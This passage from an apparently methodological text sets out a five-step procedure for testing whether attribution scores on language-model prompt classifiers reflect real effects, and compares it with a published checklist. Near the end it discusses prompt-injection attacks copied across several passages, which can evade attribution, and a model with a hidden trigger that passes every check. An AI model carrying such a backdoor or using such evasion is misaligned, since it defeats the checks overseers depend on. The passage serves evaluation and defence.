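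The two prompt classifiers, Models A and B, give 4.00 and −0.98 on their no-input controls, and their total effects are 0.02 and 5.00. Suppose 19 prompts of random words give log-odds between 3.9 and 4.1 for Model A, and between −1.3 and −0.6 for Model B. Random words change Model A's output by up to 0.1, so its effect of 0.02 is indistinguishable from noise. Model B's effect is 13 times the largest change that random words cause in its output. On a common scale, only Model B's tokens are clearly coloured, and deleting each model's strongest token noticeably changes only Model B's output.

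The meaningless prompts also test whether the blank prompt is a fair baseline. If Model A's log-odds for them had been near −3, the blank prompt would have been the exception, and the real prompt would have scored about 7 higher than random words. Their log-odds were near 4, so Model A seems to flag almost anything, and its correct label for the real prompt is no evidence that it can recognize a harmful request.

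### Comparison with the ten-item checklist

Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers more of the method than this procedure does, but it does not ask for the size of the effect:

| Step | Nearest checklist item | What the item leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| No-input control | Which baseline the study used | The model's output on that baseline |
| Three raw numbers | Which output the scores explain, and whether they were normalized | The base value, total effect and sum of absolute scores |
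| Noise floor | Random seeds, uncertainty and sanity checks | Scores for meaningless inputs |
| Common scale | How the study processed the scores for display | A requirement to use the same scale |
| Ablation | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability | A requirement to report the change in raw units |

Their example report for an image classifier gives the baseline, the number of integration steps, the approximation error and two evaluation scores, but not the classifier's output on the picture or the baseline. A study of Model A could therefore meet all ten requirements without revealing that the prompt hardly mattered.

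The checklist also requires information that the procedure omits, such as how the method represents a missing feature, which axioms it satisfies and which known failures could apply. Another researcher needs these details to reproduce the scores. Adding the base value and total effect to the checklist would take almost no extra work, because many methods already compute both.

### Costs and cases the procedure misses

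The no-input control takes one extra run. The noise floor multiplies scoring time by about 20, which adds roughly three minutes for AttnTrace and more than half an hour for TracLLM. Attribution graphs also take human time, and *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* cites an estimate of about two hours for an experienced person to analyse one prompt.

Some commercial models return only text, so the analyst must estimate probabilities by sampling replies. A few dozen replies would be enough to detect Model B's change from 0.273 to 0.982. Detecting Model A's change from 0.9820 to 0.9824 would take about a million replies with the prompt and another million without it. That precision is rarely necessary, because a smaller sample can show that the effect is too small to matter.

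Redundant passages are a harder problem. With 50 passages, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three to test, and the attack might have five copies. Removing the high-scoring passages together catches many such cases, but it fails if the attribution method gave some copies low scores.

The procedure's results also apply only to the prompts tested. A model with a hidden trigger could pass all five steps on every prompt that lacks the trigger.
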